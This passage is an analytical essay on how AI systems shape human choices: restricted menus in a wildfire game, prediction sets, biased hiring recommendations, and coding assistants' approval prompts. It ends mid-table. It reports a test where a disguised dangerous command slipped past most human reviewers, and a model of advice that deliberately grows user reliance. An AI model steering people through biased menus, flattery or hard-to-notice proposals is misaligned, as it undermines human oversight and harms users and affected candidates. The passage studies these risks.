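Players did best with margins of 0.08 to 0.12. Their average result was 29.65% better than that of unaided players and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent playing alone.

These percentages seem to describe tiles lost, because the researchers scored each tile that caught fire as minus one. Suppose unaided players lose an average of 50 tiles, an invented figure. The other two figures follow from the reported percentages.

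| Who plays | Tiles lost |
|---|---|
| Player alone | 50 |
| AI agent alone | 36.0 |
| Player choosing from the agent's menu | 35.2 |

Letting the agent play alone would have achieved about 94% of the improvement, whatever the starting figure.

The players may have contributed more than 6%. Someone who picked at random from the menu would often have taken the agent's second or third choice and would probably have done worse than the agent. The players did slightly better than the agent, which suggests they used some judgment. If random picks from the same menus lost 38 tiles, for example, the players' judgment would have saved almost three tiles. Comparing the players with random picks would measure their contribution better than either of the two reported percentages.

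The small lead over the agent is less certain than the large lead over unaided players. The search included margins of 0 and 1, which are equivalent to the agent playing alone and the player playing alone. Straitouri and colleagues point out that the best margin can therefore never do worse on average than either. But the highest of many averages will tend to beat the agent by luck, even if the players add nothing. The researchers pooled five neighbouring margins, or about 2,000 games, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.01. Several other margins also beat both the agent and the unaided players. The lead is probably real, but 2.31% may be too high because the researchers used the same games to pick the best margin and to measure its advantage. New games at a margin of 0.10 would give a fairer estimate.

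The composer's range is the set of outcomes that different menus can produce with the same chooser, and the experiment measured part of it. Changing the margin alone reduced average losses by about 30%. The full range must be wider, because the researchers never changed what the agent's scores measured.

The chooser's range is harder to judge. With three tiles to choose from at each of 20 steps, a player could make about 3.5 billion sequences of moves, but most of them might save nearly the same number of tiles. One test would be to ask some players to let as many tiles burn as they could, using only the permitted moves. Players in the experiment had no reason to try this, because the researchers doubled the pay of the top 10%.

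Some people played with every tile available, so free choice is easy to observe here, unlike in Oregon or Gary. These players lost more of the forest than those with restricted menus, even though their own goal was to save it.

### Why fewer options can help

A player can do better with fewer options even if her skill stays the same. Suppose five tiles are burning, and putting out a tile would save 10, 9, 8, 3 or 0 healthy tiles, depending on which one is chosen. The agent can tell that the best three are good but can't rank them, so it saves 9 on average when it plays alone. The player finds the best tile on offer half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. She saves 7.5 on average when she chooses among all five, and 9.25 when she chooses among the agent's three, which is more than either of them saves alone. This works because the agent prevents her worst mistakes and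 she is better than the agent at choosing among good moves.

She may also choose more carefully from a short list. If comparing only three tiles lets her find the best one 70% of the time, her average rises to 9.55. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that someone with limited attention may sensibly check only a few of 1,000 possible answers, because checking them all would take more effort than a correct answer is worth. A good short list lets them focus on the most likely answers.

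A third possible benefit is that the person knows something the AI does not. A doctor who has talked with a patient may have noticed signs missing from the record, and can use them to choose among the remaining diagnoses. The wildfire game did not test this, because the agent and the player saw the same map. Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should usually give the best decisions when the person has no extra information. This fits the agent's large lead over unaided players, though the agent was imperfect, so players had some room to improve on it.

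### Prediction sets as restricted menus

The wildfire system grew out of earlier work on tasks with one right answer, such as identifying the object in a photograph. In these tasks the menu is a prediction set, a list of the answers that a classifier scores as plausible. Designers commonly build one with conformal prediction. They run the classifier on, say, 99 cases with known answers, note the score it gives the right answer in each, and choose a cutoff that the right answer reached in 95 of the 99. For a new case, the list contains every answer that reaches the cutoff, and it should include the right one about 95% of the time if the new cases resemble the old ones.

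Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists on 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as chair, bear and truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. Participants who had to choose from the list were more accurate, at every setting worth considering, than those who could also select "Other" and name a different category. When the list contained the right answer, people did better with shorter lists, except when the photographs were easy.

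The extra option made people less accurate, which can happen when the list usually contains the right answer. If it does in 95 cases out of 100, "Other" can help in at most five. It does harm whenever someone rejects a list from which they would have chosen correctly. If people use "Other" to get half of the five bad cases right, but also reject three lists from which they would have chosen correctly, they gain 2.5 correct answers and lose 3.

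Being able to refuse the options offered protected Oregon's voters and the restaurant assistant's users because the person or system choosing those options had a different goal from theirs. The classifier had no competing goal and was more accurate than its users, so they had less to gain by choosing outside its list.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that short lists are useful. A Google tool lists possible skin conditions based on photographs and a patient's history, and in one study physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. That study supports offering clinicians a list, but not restricting them to it.

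### Counterfactual harm

In the wildfire game, wrongly excluding a move may do little harm. If the agent dropped the tile worth 10 in the earlier example and left those worth 9 and 8, the player would still save 8.5 on average, more than she would alone. But if a photograph shows a bear and the list contains only "dog" and "cat", a person who would have recognized the bear is certain to be wrong.

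*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. A system causes it when a person who would have been right alone would be wrong with the system. Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise is an older idea, but the paper was the first to study this kind of harm in prediction sets.

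Average accuracy can improve even when a system causes a lot of such harm. Suppose people get 76 of 100 cases right alone and 85 right with a system. The system may have corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or corrected 19 and caused ten. If the cases are patients, the second possibility means that ten people were misdiagnosed who would have been diagnosed correctly without the system, and they have a serious complaint.

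Harm is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same person answering the same question for the first time both with and without the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez therefore assume that removing wrong answers never causes someone to miss a right answer that is still on the list. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the person was right alone and the list omits the right answer. Designers can count these cases before anyone uses the system, using answers from people who worked alone. An earlier definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues started from what people do with the system, so measuring harm required running the system and possibly causing that harm.

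The method then lengthens the lists until:

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of test cases, h is the number in which the person was right but the list would have omitted the right answer, and α is the largest average rate of harm the designers will accept. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, h can be at most 9. If the current lists would have caused harm in 14 cases, the designers must make them longer.

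In tests on the same kind of distorted photographs, every degree of narrowing caused some harm. When the researchers set the limit on harm at 1%, the lists that made people most accurate exceeded it. A person therefore has to decide how many correct answers people may lose in exchange for higher average accuracy.

The central assumption may also be wrong, since a shorter list could confuse someone who would have been right alone. The researchers offer a weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right answer don't make people less accurate on average. Experiments can check this, but it gives only a range for the amount of harm. The upper end of the range is the lower end plus the share of cases in which the person was wrong alone but the list contains the right answer. People were wrong alone on about 24% of the photographs in the 2023 experiment, so the upper end could be up to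 24 percentage points higher.

The measure also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so missing a melanoma counts the same as confusing two harmless rashes. And it counts lucky guesses as correct decisions. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who judges correctly that a patient's symptoms point to melanoma, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. They use it to show why hindsight is a poor test of a decision. If another doctor had guessed psoriasis for no good reason, the measure would count a list without psoriasis as harmful to that patient.

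In a later paper, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert first proposes a set of answers, then the AI removes some and adds others. The designers limit how often the AI drops a right answer that the expert had included, and set a minimum for how often it adds a right answer that the expert had missed. The AI uses one cutoff for answers on the expert's list and another for the rest, so it can require stronger evidence before overruling the expert. In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical diagnosis from text, the combined sets included the right answer more often than sets from the expert or the AI alone, were shorter, or both.

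This arrangement also leaves a record of what the expert considered before the AI changed the list. But Noorani and colleagues expect experts to adapt. An expert who learns that the AI will shorten her list might include answers she doesn't believe in, and the original limits on harm would then no longer hold. To handle this, the researchers also provide a version that adjusts its cutoffs after each case, but it works only if someone finds out the right answer soon afterward.

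### How people use a list

These methods treat the list as a limit on what people may choose, but people often use it differently when they can. Hullman and colleagues distinguish people who use a list to check an answer they already have from people who use it to decide which answers to consider. They report that participants in an image-labelling study described doing both. In interviews, clinicians spoke of using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

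A compulsory list is a poor way to check a doctor's diagnosis. If her diagnosis isn't on the list, she has to abandon it however strong her evidence is, whereas an advisory list would give her a reason to look again and still let her keep it.

The best length for a list depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which uses collections of plant and animal photographs, compares a simulated expert, who always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list, with a simulated guesser, who picks from the list at random. Suppose a list of four contains the right answer 90% of the time, and a list of one contains it 80% of the time. Lengthening the list from one answer to four raises the expert's accuracy from 80% to 90% but lowers the guesser's from 80% to 22.5%. A designer who sets the length for the average user may therefore remove right answers that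 experts would have recognized.

A prediction set also doesn't show which of its answers is most likely, and its 95% is an average over many cases. The rate may be far lower for a rare disease or plant, so a doctor who takes 95% to be the chance for the patient in front of her may trust the list too much. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single way of using such a set is best for someone who wants the best average result. Cautious people have a clearer rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed possibilities is least bad. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops this approach by working out which decisions and sets give the lowest expected loss in the worst situation consistent with the promised 95%.

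### The same rule with a different score

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the wildfire result comes from one simple game. Every game ended with a score that everyone accepted, so the researchers could tell which margin was best. A city that closes its night bus routes gets no such score, because residents disagree about how to weigh a late shift worker's journey against a student's, and nobody sees what the rejected plans would have done.

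Most importantly, the agent and the players had the same goal, but the rule doesn't require this. It keeps whichever options score highest, whether the score measures trees saved, water used or damage to one landowner's property.

The five tiles from earlier show what a different score would do. Choosing them saves 10, 9, 8, 3 and 0 healthy tiles, respectively. The player finds the best tile on offer half the time, and she saves 7.5 on average if she can choose any of the five. In each row below, the agent keeps three of them.

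| What the score measures | Agent alone saves | Player with the menu saves |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tiles saved | 9 | 9.25 |
| Something unrelated | 6 | 6.9 |
| The opposite of what the player wants | 0 | 4.75 |

The restriction helps her only in the first row. In the third, the agent removes her two best moves, and she does worse than she would alone. Yet her own judgment matters much more there, because the agent alone would save nothing. The screen would look much the same in all three cases, with some tiles bright and others faded. A skilled player might notice that good moves kept disappearing, but a beginner would probably assume that the agent knew better.

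The search for the margin can provide some protection. If the designers choose the margin by counting the healthy tiles that players save, a bad score will lead them to widen it. In the third row, the player would do best with a margin of 1, so the designers would give her back every move. But if they choose the margin by the agent's own score, they will narrow it to 0 and leave her only the move that saves nothing. Whoever defines success in that search therefore has much of the control, even if someone else built the agent.

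This protection depends on averages, so it can miss a score that is right for most fires but badly wrong for a rare kind. It also requires a record of outcomes under different margins, including cases where people could choose freely. An organization that always restricts its staff would have no such record and could not tell whether the restriction was still helping.

Another approach is to leave every action available and show the likely results of each. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies prediction sets for outcomes that depend on the action taken. In the wildfire game, such a display might show that the player would probably lose 20 to 30 tiles if she put out one tile and 35 to 50 if she put out another. She could then see why the agent preferred the first and overrule it if she had a good reason, though the experiment with "Other" suggests that some people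 would overrule it without one.

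## Hiring decisions with AI recommendations and every candidate visible

In the wildfire game, players could not select the tiles that the agent had faded. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested a milder influence by asking people to choose job applicants with help from an AI system that put a green check or a red cross beside each one. Participants could still see every applicant and choose any of them, so any effect came from marking the options, not removing them.

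The 528 participants were U.S. residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They considered applicants for 16 occupations. Eight, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. For each decision, a participant read a job description and five resumes and had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

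Two of the five candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified for the job. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and heritage organizations indicated race. A separate group of people had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the four closest in quality for each occupation.

Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations. Each participant made one decision without recommendations, then three with them, in random order. In one of these three, the system recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In another, it recommended both candidates from one group and nobody from the other. In the third, the bias was more moderate. The researchers either copied the bias of three language models that had ranked similar resumes or reversed its direction.

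The table gives the share of decisions that favoured white candidates. A participant's decision counted as favouring white candidates if two of the three people they chose were white. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Whom the AI favoured | AI, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
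| Neither group | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| White candidates, usually | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| White candidates, always | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Non-white candidates, usually | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Non-white candidates, always | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People followed the marks in both directions. The effect of the strongest bias was clear for both types of job, but some comparisons with the moderate bias were not statistically significant. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) gives only the figures for high-paid jobs, where the strongest bias had slightly more effect.

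### What the marks changed for a candidate

The researchers excluded the 15% of decisions in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. In each of these, the participant in effect chose which one of four qualified people to leave out. The 90% figure means that when the AI always favoured white candidates for high-paid jobs, the person left out was non-white nine times out of ten.

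Without recommendations, each qualified candidate for a high-paid job had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the recommendations were most strongly biased towards white candidates, a white candidate's chance rose to 95% and an equally qualified non-white candidate's fell to 55%. A system that hid both non-white candidates would have reduced their chance to zero, whatever the participant thought of them.

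Dahl's formula works well here because the researchers observed choices both with and without the marks. For a white majority in high-paid jobs, it gives 0.904 − 0.493, or about 0.41. A measure that counted only missing options would give zero, since all five candidates were always available.

The people choosing lost little, because the four candidates were about equally good. The harm was to the candidates, who had no part in the decision. The candidates' similar quality also limits what the result shows about other cases. A mark that settles a near tie might not lead anyone to reject a much better applicant, and the experiment did not test whether it would.

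### A bias test taken beforehand

Some randomly chosen participants took an implicit association test before seeing any resumes, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts items into paired categories, in this case race and status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

Participants who took the test first showed about 13% more preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs. In comparisons of white and Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs. Wilson and colleagues interpret both changes as a move away from stereotypes. The overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

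They also suggest that such a test could make people more resilient to biased AI. The evidence for this is weak. The 13% figure averages over decisions with and without recommendations, so it does not show that people followed the marks less. Two other results are more directly relevant, but neither was significant, though one came close (p = 0.058). People's scores on the association test did not significantly help predict their choices either.

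### Deference, trust or little effort

Kyra Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious. They may have deferred to the system even when they had grounds to doubt it, reasonably trusted a tool they believed was accurate, or followed its recommendations to save reading.

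Trust would have been reasonable for many participants. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so anyone who checked saw that it was right about at least that. And if someone can't tell the qualified candidates apart, even a slightly useful tool is worth following every time. If it recommends the better of two similar candidates 55% of the time, always following it beats guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A person who follows a tool 90% of the time may therefore think it is only a little better than chance.

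Participants also had little chance to discover the bias, because each saw its strongest version only once. A system that ignored race and recommended two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both white candidates one time in six, so a single screen was only weak evidence of bias. A recruiter who used the same system for a hundred jobs would have much better evidence.

One reason to suspect low effort is that pay did not depend on how well participants chose. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes of work, whereas the wildfire researchers doubled the pay of their best players. Excluding decisions that contained the unqualified candidate removed some careless answers, but not all. Someone who picked the two recommended candidates and a third at random would pick the unqualified one only a third of the time. The other two-thirds of such decisions would stay in the data and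 look like perfect agreement with the AI. If the 15% failure rate also applied to decisions with marks, up to 45% of those could have come from people choosing this way.

There is some evidence that participants deferred to the AI. When the system always recommended non-white candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-paid jobs than in decisions made without AI. But only 8% of participants gave that rating, so the figure probably comes from about ten people. They also gave their ratings after the task, and may have thought differently while choosing.

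The design does rule out some other explanations. People's existing racial preferences cannot explain why their choices moved in both directions with the marks. Random clicking would have produced an even split. Fatigue is also unlikely, because the neutral and biased recommendations came in random order.

The experiment cannot separate deference, trust and low effort, because any of the three would lead people to follow the marks. Two changes would help.

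| Change | If people defer | If people trust the tool's accuracy | If people save effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a large bonus for good choices | Still follow | Still follow | Follow less |
| Say that the tool does no better than chance | Still follow | Follow less | Still follow |

Professional recruiters have more at stake, but they too may save effort. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Longer use could also make approval habitual, as it could with coding assistants, or it could make people more independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually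 returned to their earlier habits.

### Ranked lists that employers don't finish

Participants in the experiment had only five resumes to read. Employers often have many more, and their software ranks them. If an employer stops reading before reaching a low-ranked applicant, the effect is the same as if the software had removed her from the list.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines about 61,000 coding jobs from between 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. The site ranked applicants mostly by their reputation and past performance there, and ignored their prices and what they wrote. Before ChatGPT's release, the average job attracted 29 applications, and employers considered about 12 of them. Afterwards it attracted 63, and employers considered about 17, so about 46 applicants per job went unconsidered.

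The researchers estimated these counts by inferring which applications employers had considered from clicks, arrival times and rank. They assumed that an employer who opened one application had probably considered everything above it, and that employers were more likely to consider high-ranked applications. The figures therefore suggest how many applications employers considered, but cannot prove that a low rank caused employers to overlook an application.

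Suppose an employer reads only the top 17 of 63 ranked applications and hires the person she likes best. By the formulas from the ten-option example, she will on average get about her third or fourth choice of the 63 if the ranking has nothing to do with her preferences. If whoever designs the ranking knows her preferences and works against them, she could end up with her 47th choice. The order alone can mislead her only because she stops before comparing all the applications.

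Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters viewed an average of 105.7 CVs per job (median 84), clicked on about 24 for more detail, and contacted about 23 people. A view means seeing a short summary in either the recommended list or the recruiter's own search results, so these numbers do not show how far down any one list recruiters read.

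Jobindex recruiters can also ignore the recommendations, as they did for 37% of jobs. They can search for other people whether or not they look at the list. Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which women and men in the database reached each stage. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.7 means that women were 70% as likely as men to reach that stage.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
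|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters found themselves after viewing the list | 0.876 |

The candidates recruiters added were more gender-balanced than those they accepted from the AI. In the online experiment, by contrast, participants largely reproduced the system's bias, but the two studies are hard to compare. In the recruiter study, the participants were professionals, the bias concerned gender, and the site hid names and photos. The recruiters also chose which jobs to view the list for, partly based on how difficult a job seemed, so viewing it may not have caused the better balance in their later searches.

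### What Article 14 lets an overseer do

The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

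The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The participants in the hiring experiment could already see every candidate and freely override any mark. Most still followed the system because nothing on the screen looked wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether an overseer would have to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness in hiring. A system can recommend a qualified person every time and still discriminate, so an overseer who only checks each recommendation for mistakes will miss the discrimination.

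When software filters applicants, the power to override is weaker still. Suppose 63 people apply and the recruiter sees ten. She can reject any or all of the ten, but she can't interview someone she doesn't know about. She is like an Oregon voter who could reject the school board's budget but not propose another. Her fallback is to stop using the system and read all 63 applications, which would take more than three hours at three minutes each. That fallback isn't realistic with a database of 180,000 CVs.

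Article 14 does not expressly require the system to show her the applicants it rejected, or to let her add one. There is a good argument that it implies a right to see the rejected applicants, because she is supposed to understand the system's limits and nobody can judge a filter by looking only at what passes through it. If it drops every applicant over 50, the ten who remain may all look suitable. But a provider could reply that the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow something less, such as a summary of how the filter works. The argument for a right to add people is weaker, because searching for further candidates goes beyond correcting the system's output.

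Even under the working conditions that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, a recruiter might not know which candidates the AI system left out. Under those conditions, overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it was wrong, face no career penalty for overriding it when their employer measures speed, and see its confidence and reasons when they decide.

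Software can make it easier to look beyond the top of the list. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that shows recruiters the usual ranking alongside a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain. Recruiters can choose how many of these candidates to see. This would help an unusual applicant whose rank is uncertain, but not one whom the system wrongly ranks last with high confidence. Recruiters could give that applicant a chance too by opening a few low-ranked applications at random.

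It is hard to prove that marks had an effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove automation bias. An employer could produce better evidence by copying the experiment and hiding the marks in a random share of decisions. If the marks changed recruiters' choices as much as they changed the participants', a few dozen decisions with the marks and a few dozen without would usually be enough to show the effect. Detecting a smaller bias would take many more. The employer would also have to know the applicants' race, and a system designed to hide race may not record it.

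## Coding assistants that ask for approval

A programmer working with a coding assistant usually sees one proposal at a time, whereas participants in the hiring experiment could see every candidate. How she can respond to a proposal depends on how the assistant asks for approval.

Coding assistants are language models that read and edit a project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Before some of these steps, they stop to ask the programmer a question and wait for an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code asks in three ways: it requests permission to run one command, requests approval of a whole plan, or presents a multiple-choice question.

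### One command, one plan or several options

A permission prompt shows a single command. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the assistant asks to run a project's tests, and the user has four answers, three of which run the command: yes, yes and don't ask again for similar commands, yes and switch to a mode that asks less often, and no. A plain no ends the assistant's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the assistant continues with the comment as guidance. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions in the same project, so one answer can approve many later commands without asking the user.

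Plan approval comes earlier in the work. The assistant studies the files and drafts a plan, and it normally changes no source code until the user accepts. Anthropic explains that she can accept in two ways, depending on how closely she wants to supervise the edits, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. She can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement in another assistant.

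The model writes both its multiple-choice questions and the options for answering them. For example, it might ask which database a new project should use. Anthropic's current guide for developers building their own applications on Claude allows one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each. According to the guide, the options won't always include what the user wants, so it shows developers how to add an "Other" choice where the user can type an answer.

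| Form | Who composes the menu | What rejection leads to | Can the user add an option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | The assistant picks the command, and Anthropic fixed the possible answers | The assistant stops, or continues with the user's comment | Only by describing it in a comment |
| A whole plan | The assistant | More planning | Yes, by asking for changes or editing the plan |
| Multiple-choice question | The assistant | A general reply in place of a choice, if the application allows one | Yes, if the application accepts typed answers |

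The application's developer has some agenda control too, because leaving out the text box limits the user to the model's options. LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, describes a question tool in *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* that always includes "Other".

In the ten-option example, a hostile composer that knows the chooser's ranking and shows her three options can leave her with one worth only 3. Suppose she can also type an answer, and she thinks of two options outside the menu that the composer can't predict. The lowest average result it can impose on her is then about 8.3. With a random menu, thinking of two more options raises her average only from 8.25 to 9.17. Being able to type an answer therefore protects her mainly against a bad menu, and only if she knows the field. It doesn't help a beginner who has never heard of the other databases.

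According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the company built the question tool because answering questions in plain text seemed to take users unnecessarily long. The designers first tried attaching the questions to a finished plan, but this confused the model because the answers might contradict the plan. The version they settled on pauses the assistant's work until the user answers.

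Coding assistants also need a fallback for when users don't answer a question. In July 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer continues past an unanswered question unless the user has set a time limit. When that limit runs out, the assistant goes ahead with whichever option is already selected on the screen (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). Whatever sets the starting selection therefore determines the outcome when the user doesn't respond.

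Time limits can also cut off users who are still answering. In the forum post *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of another assistant, Cursor, complained that it sometimes asked up to ten questions at once and continued before the user could finish, losing the answers already written.

### What users approve and refuse

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to support starting new sessions on several of its subscriptions in a mode where software, not the user, reviews most actions. It therefore had a reason to show that people review prompts badly, which matters when a figure has more than one plausible explanation.

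Its strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

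Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Tiredness or habit is a plausible but incomplete explanation for this fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they will make up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth prompt. Even early in a session, before they had much time to tire, about five testers in six approved the command.

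The test environment may also have made people careless. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real harm. A programmer working on her own files has more reason to read each command, though she may also have answered thousands of prompts before.

If a tester would almost never have typed the dangerous command unprompted, proposing it raised the chance of approval from about zero to 86.4%, so M in Dahl's formula is about 0.86, a large value. In that environment, the composer's range included an outcome nobody should have wanted. This figure measures what an assistant could get people to approve, not what Claude Code normally proposes.

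Many users also arrange to see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. The 97% figure covers only the commands for which the assistant still asked for approval.

### Why 97% approval does not measure agenda control

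Most proposals may match what the user wanted. A user who asks for a bug fix will probably want to run the tests afterwards, and might have typed the test command herself. If all her approvals are like this, the assistant saves her some typing but doesn't change the outcome.

The same approval rate could also hide a lot of influence. Suppose a user never refuses a command she wants, and refuses unwanted ones only as often as the testers refused the dangerous one. To produce a 3% refusal rate, the share of unwanted proposals would have to be:

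0.03 / 0.136 ≈ 0.22

A user who approves 97 of 100 proposals and rejects only unwanted ones might have seen 22 unwanted proposals and approved 19 of them, or seen only three and caught them all. Neither case is an estimate for real users, because most unwanted commands are probably clumsy rather than dangerous, and people may notice clumsy ones at a different rate.

To measure agenda control, a researcher would have to change the proposal while keeping the task the same. Suppose a program needs to store its users' settings, and either a plain file or a database would work. One randomly chosen group of programmers sees a plan that uses a file, and another sees one that uses a database. To approximate free choice, a third group sees both plans, described equally well, and can add its own.

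Suppose 60% of the third group choose the file. If 85% end up with a file when the assistant proposes one, but only 20% do when it proposes a database, then:

effect of the proposal = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

The assistant's choice of proposal would decide the outcome for about two-thirds of the programmers. If the two figures were 62% and 57%, the effect would be only 0.05, because most programmers who wanted something else would have asked for it. An assistant that usually proposed what programmers wanted could have a very high approval rate whether the effect was large or small.

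Anthropic's experiment changed the proposal only to something that no careful person would accept. It therefore measures how often people miss an obvious danger, which is important for security, but not how often they accept a reasonable plan when they would have preferred a different one. Single commands are also poorly suited to studying this, since there is often only one sensible way to run a project's tests, while plans leave more room for disagreement.

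### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users often reject a plan in order to amend it. Someone who wants to change one step can choose "No, keep planning", the same answer as someone who dislikes the whole approach. If users reject 39% of drafts, including revised ones, and keep going until they are satisfied, they eventually approve every plan, after an average of 1/0.61, or about 1.6, drafts. The rejection rate then measures how often people revise plans, not how often they refuse them. Oregon's voters could also reject a budget and wait for another, but they couldn't use their ballots to tell the school board what to change.

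This can't be the whole explanation, because users can also comment when they refuse a command, yet they refuse only 3% of commands. Short commands may contain little to change. Some changes to plans may also not count as rejections, since a user can edit the plan herself and then approve it.

Plans also contain more decisions. If a plan contains 16 separate decisions, and users object to each of them only 3% of the time, the chance that they object to at least one is:

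1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

This happens to match the rejection rate Anthropic reported. The number 16 is invented, and real decisions within a plan are not independent, but the calculation shows that people could reject 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than they read commands.

Anthropic thinks people scrutinize plans more than permission prompts, which is plausible because they may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day and far fewer plans. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the assistant has not built anything yet, while refusing a command can interrupt half-finished work.

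The tasks probably differ as well. xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements and major restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes. If Claude Code's users follow a similar practice, they see plans mostly when the assistant has the least information about what they want. The assistant would then guess wrong more often, and users would reject more plans even if they were no more careful.

Records of what happened after each rejection would help separate these explanations. If users approve most rejected plans after one small change, they are mainly using rejection to amend plans. To test whether people read plans more closely than prompts, researchers could put one clearly dangerous step into a plan, as the tester study did with a prompt, and see whether more than 13.6% of people notice it. They could also present the same decisions to some users as one plan and to others as a series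 of prompts. If the second group objected to far fewer of the decisions, the form of the question would be affecting the outcome.

Amendment and the larger number of decisions could together account for most of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

### A model in which reliance grows

So far, the user's willingness to accept a proposal has been either fixed or changing within a session. Over a longer relationship, the assistant's messages may also change it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

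Oberman's model challenges an old idea in AI safety, that a system which can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. The model describes reliance with a number ε (epsilon), the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, reliance becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

δ (delta) is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) is how strongly the message encourages reliance. A flattering message that makes the user feel dependent has a high η, while a plain answer can have an η of zero. Because of the factor 1 − ε, a message adds less reliance when the user already relies heavily on the advice.

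Suppose a user follows the advice 10% of the time, her reliance fades by 5% each round, and every message has an η of 0.2.

| Round | Reliance that remains | Reliance that the message adds | New reliance |
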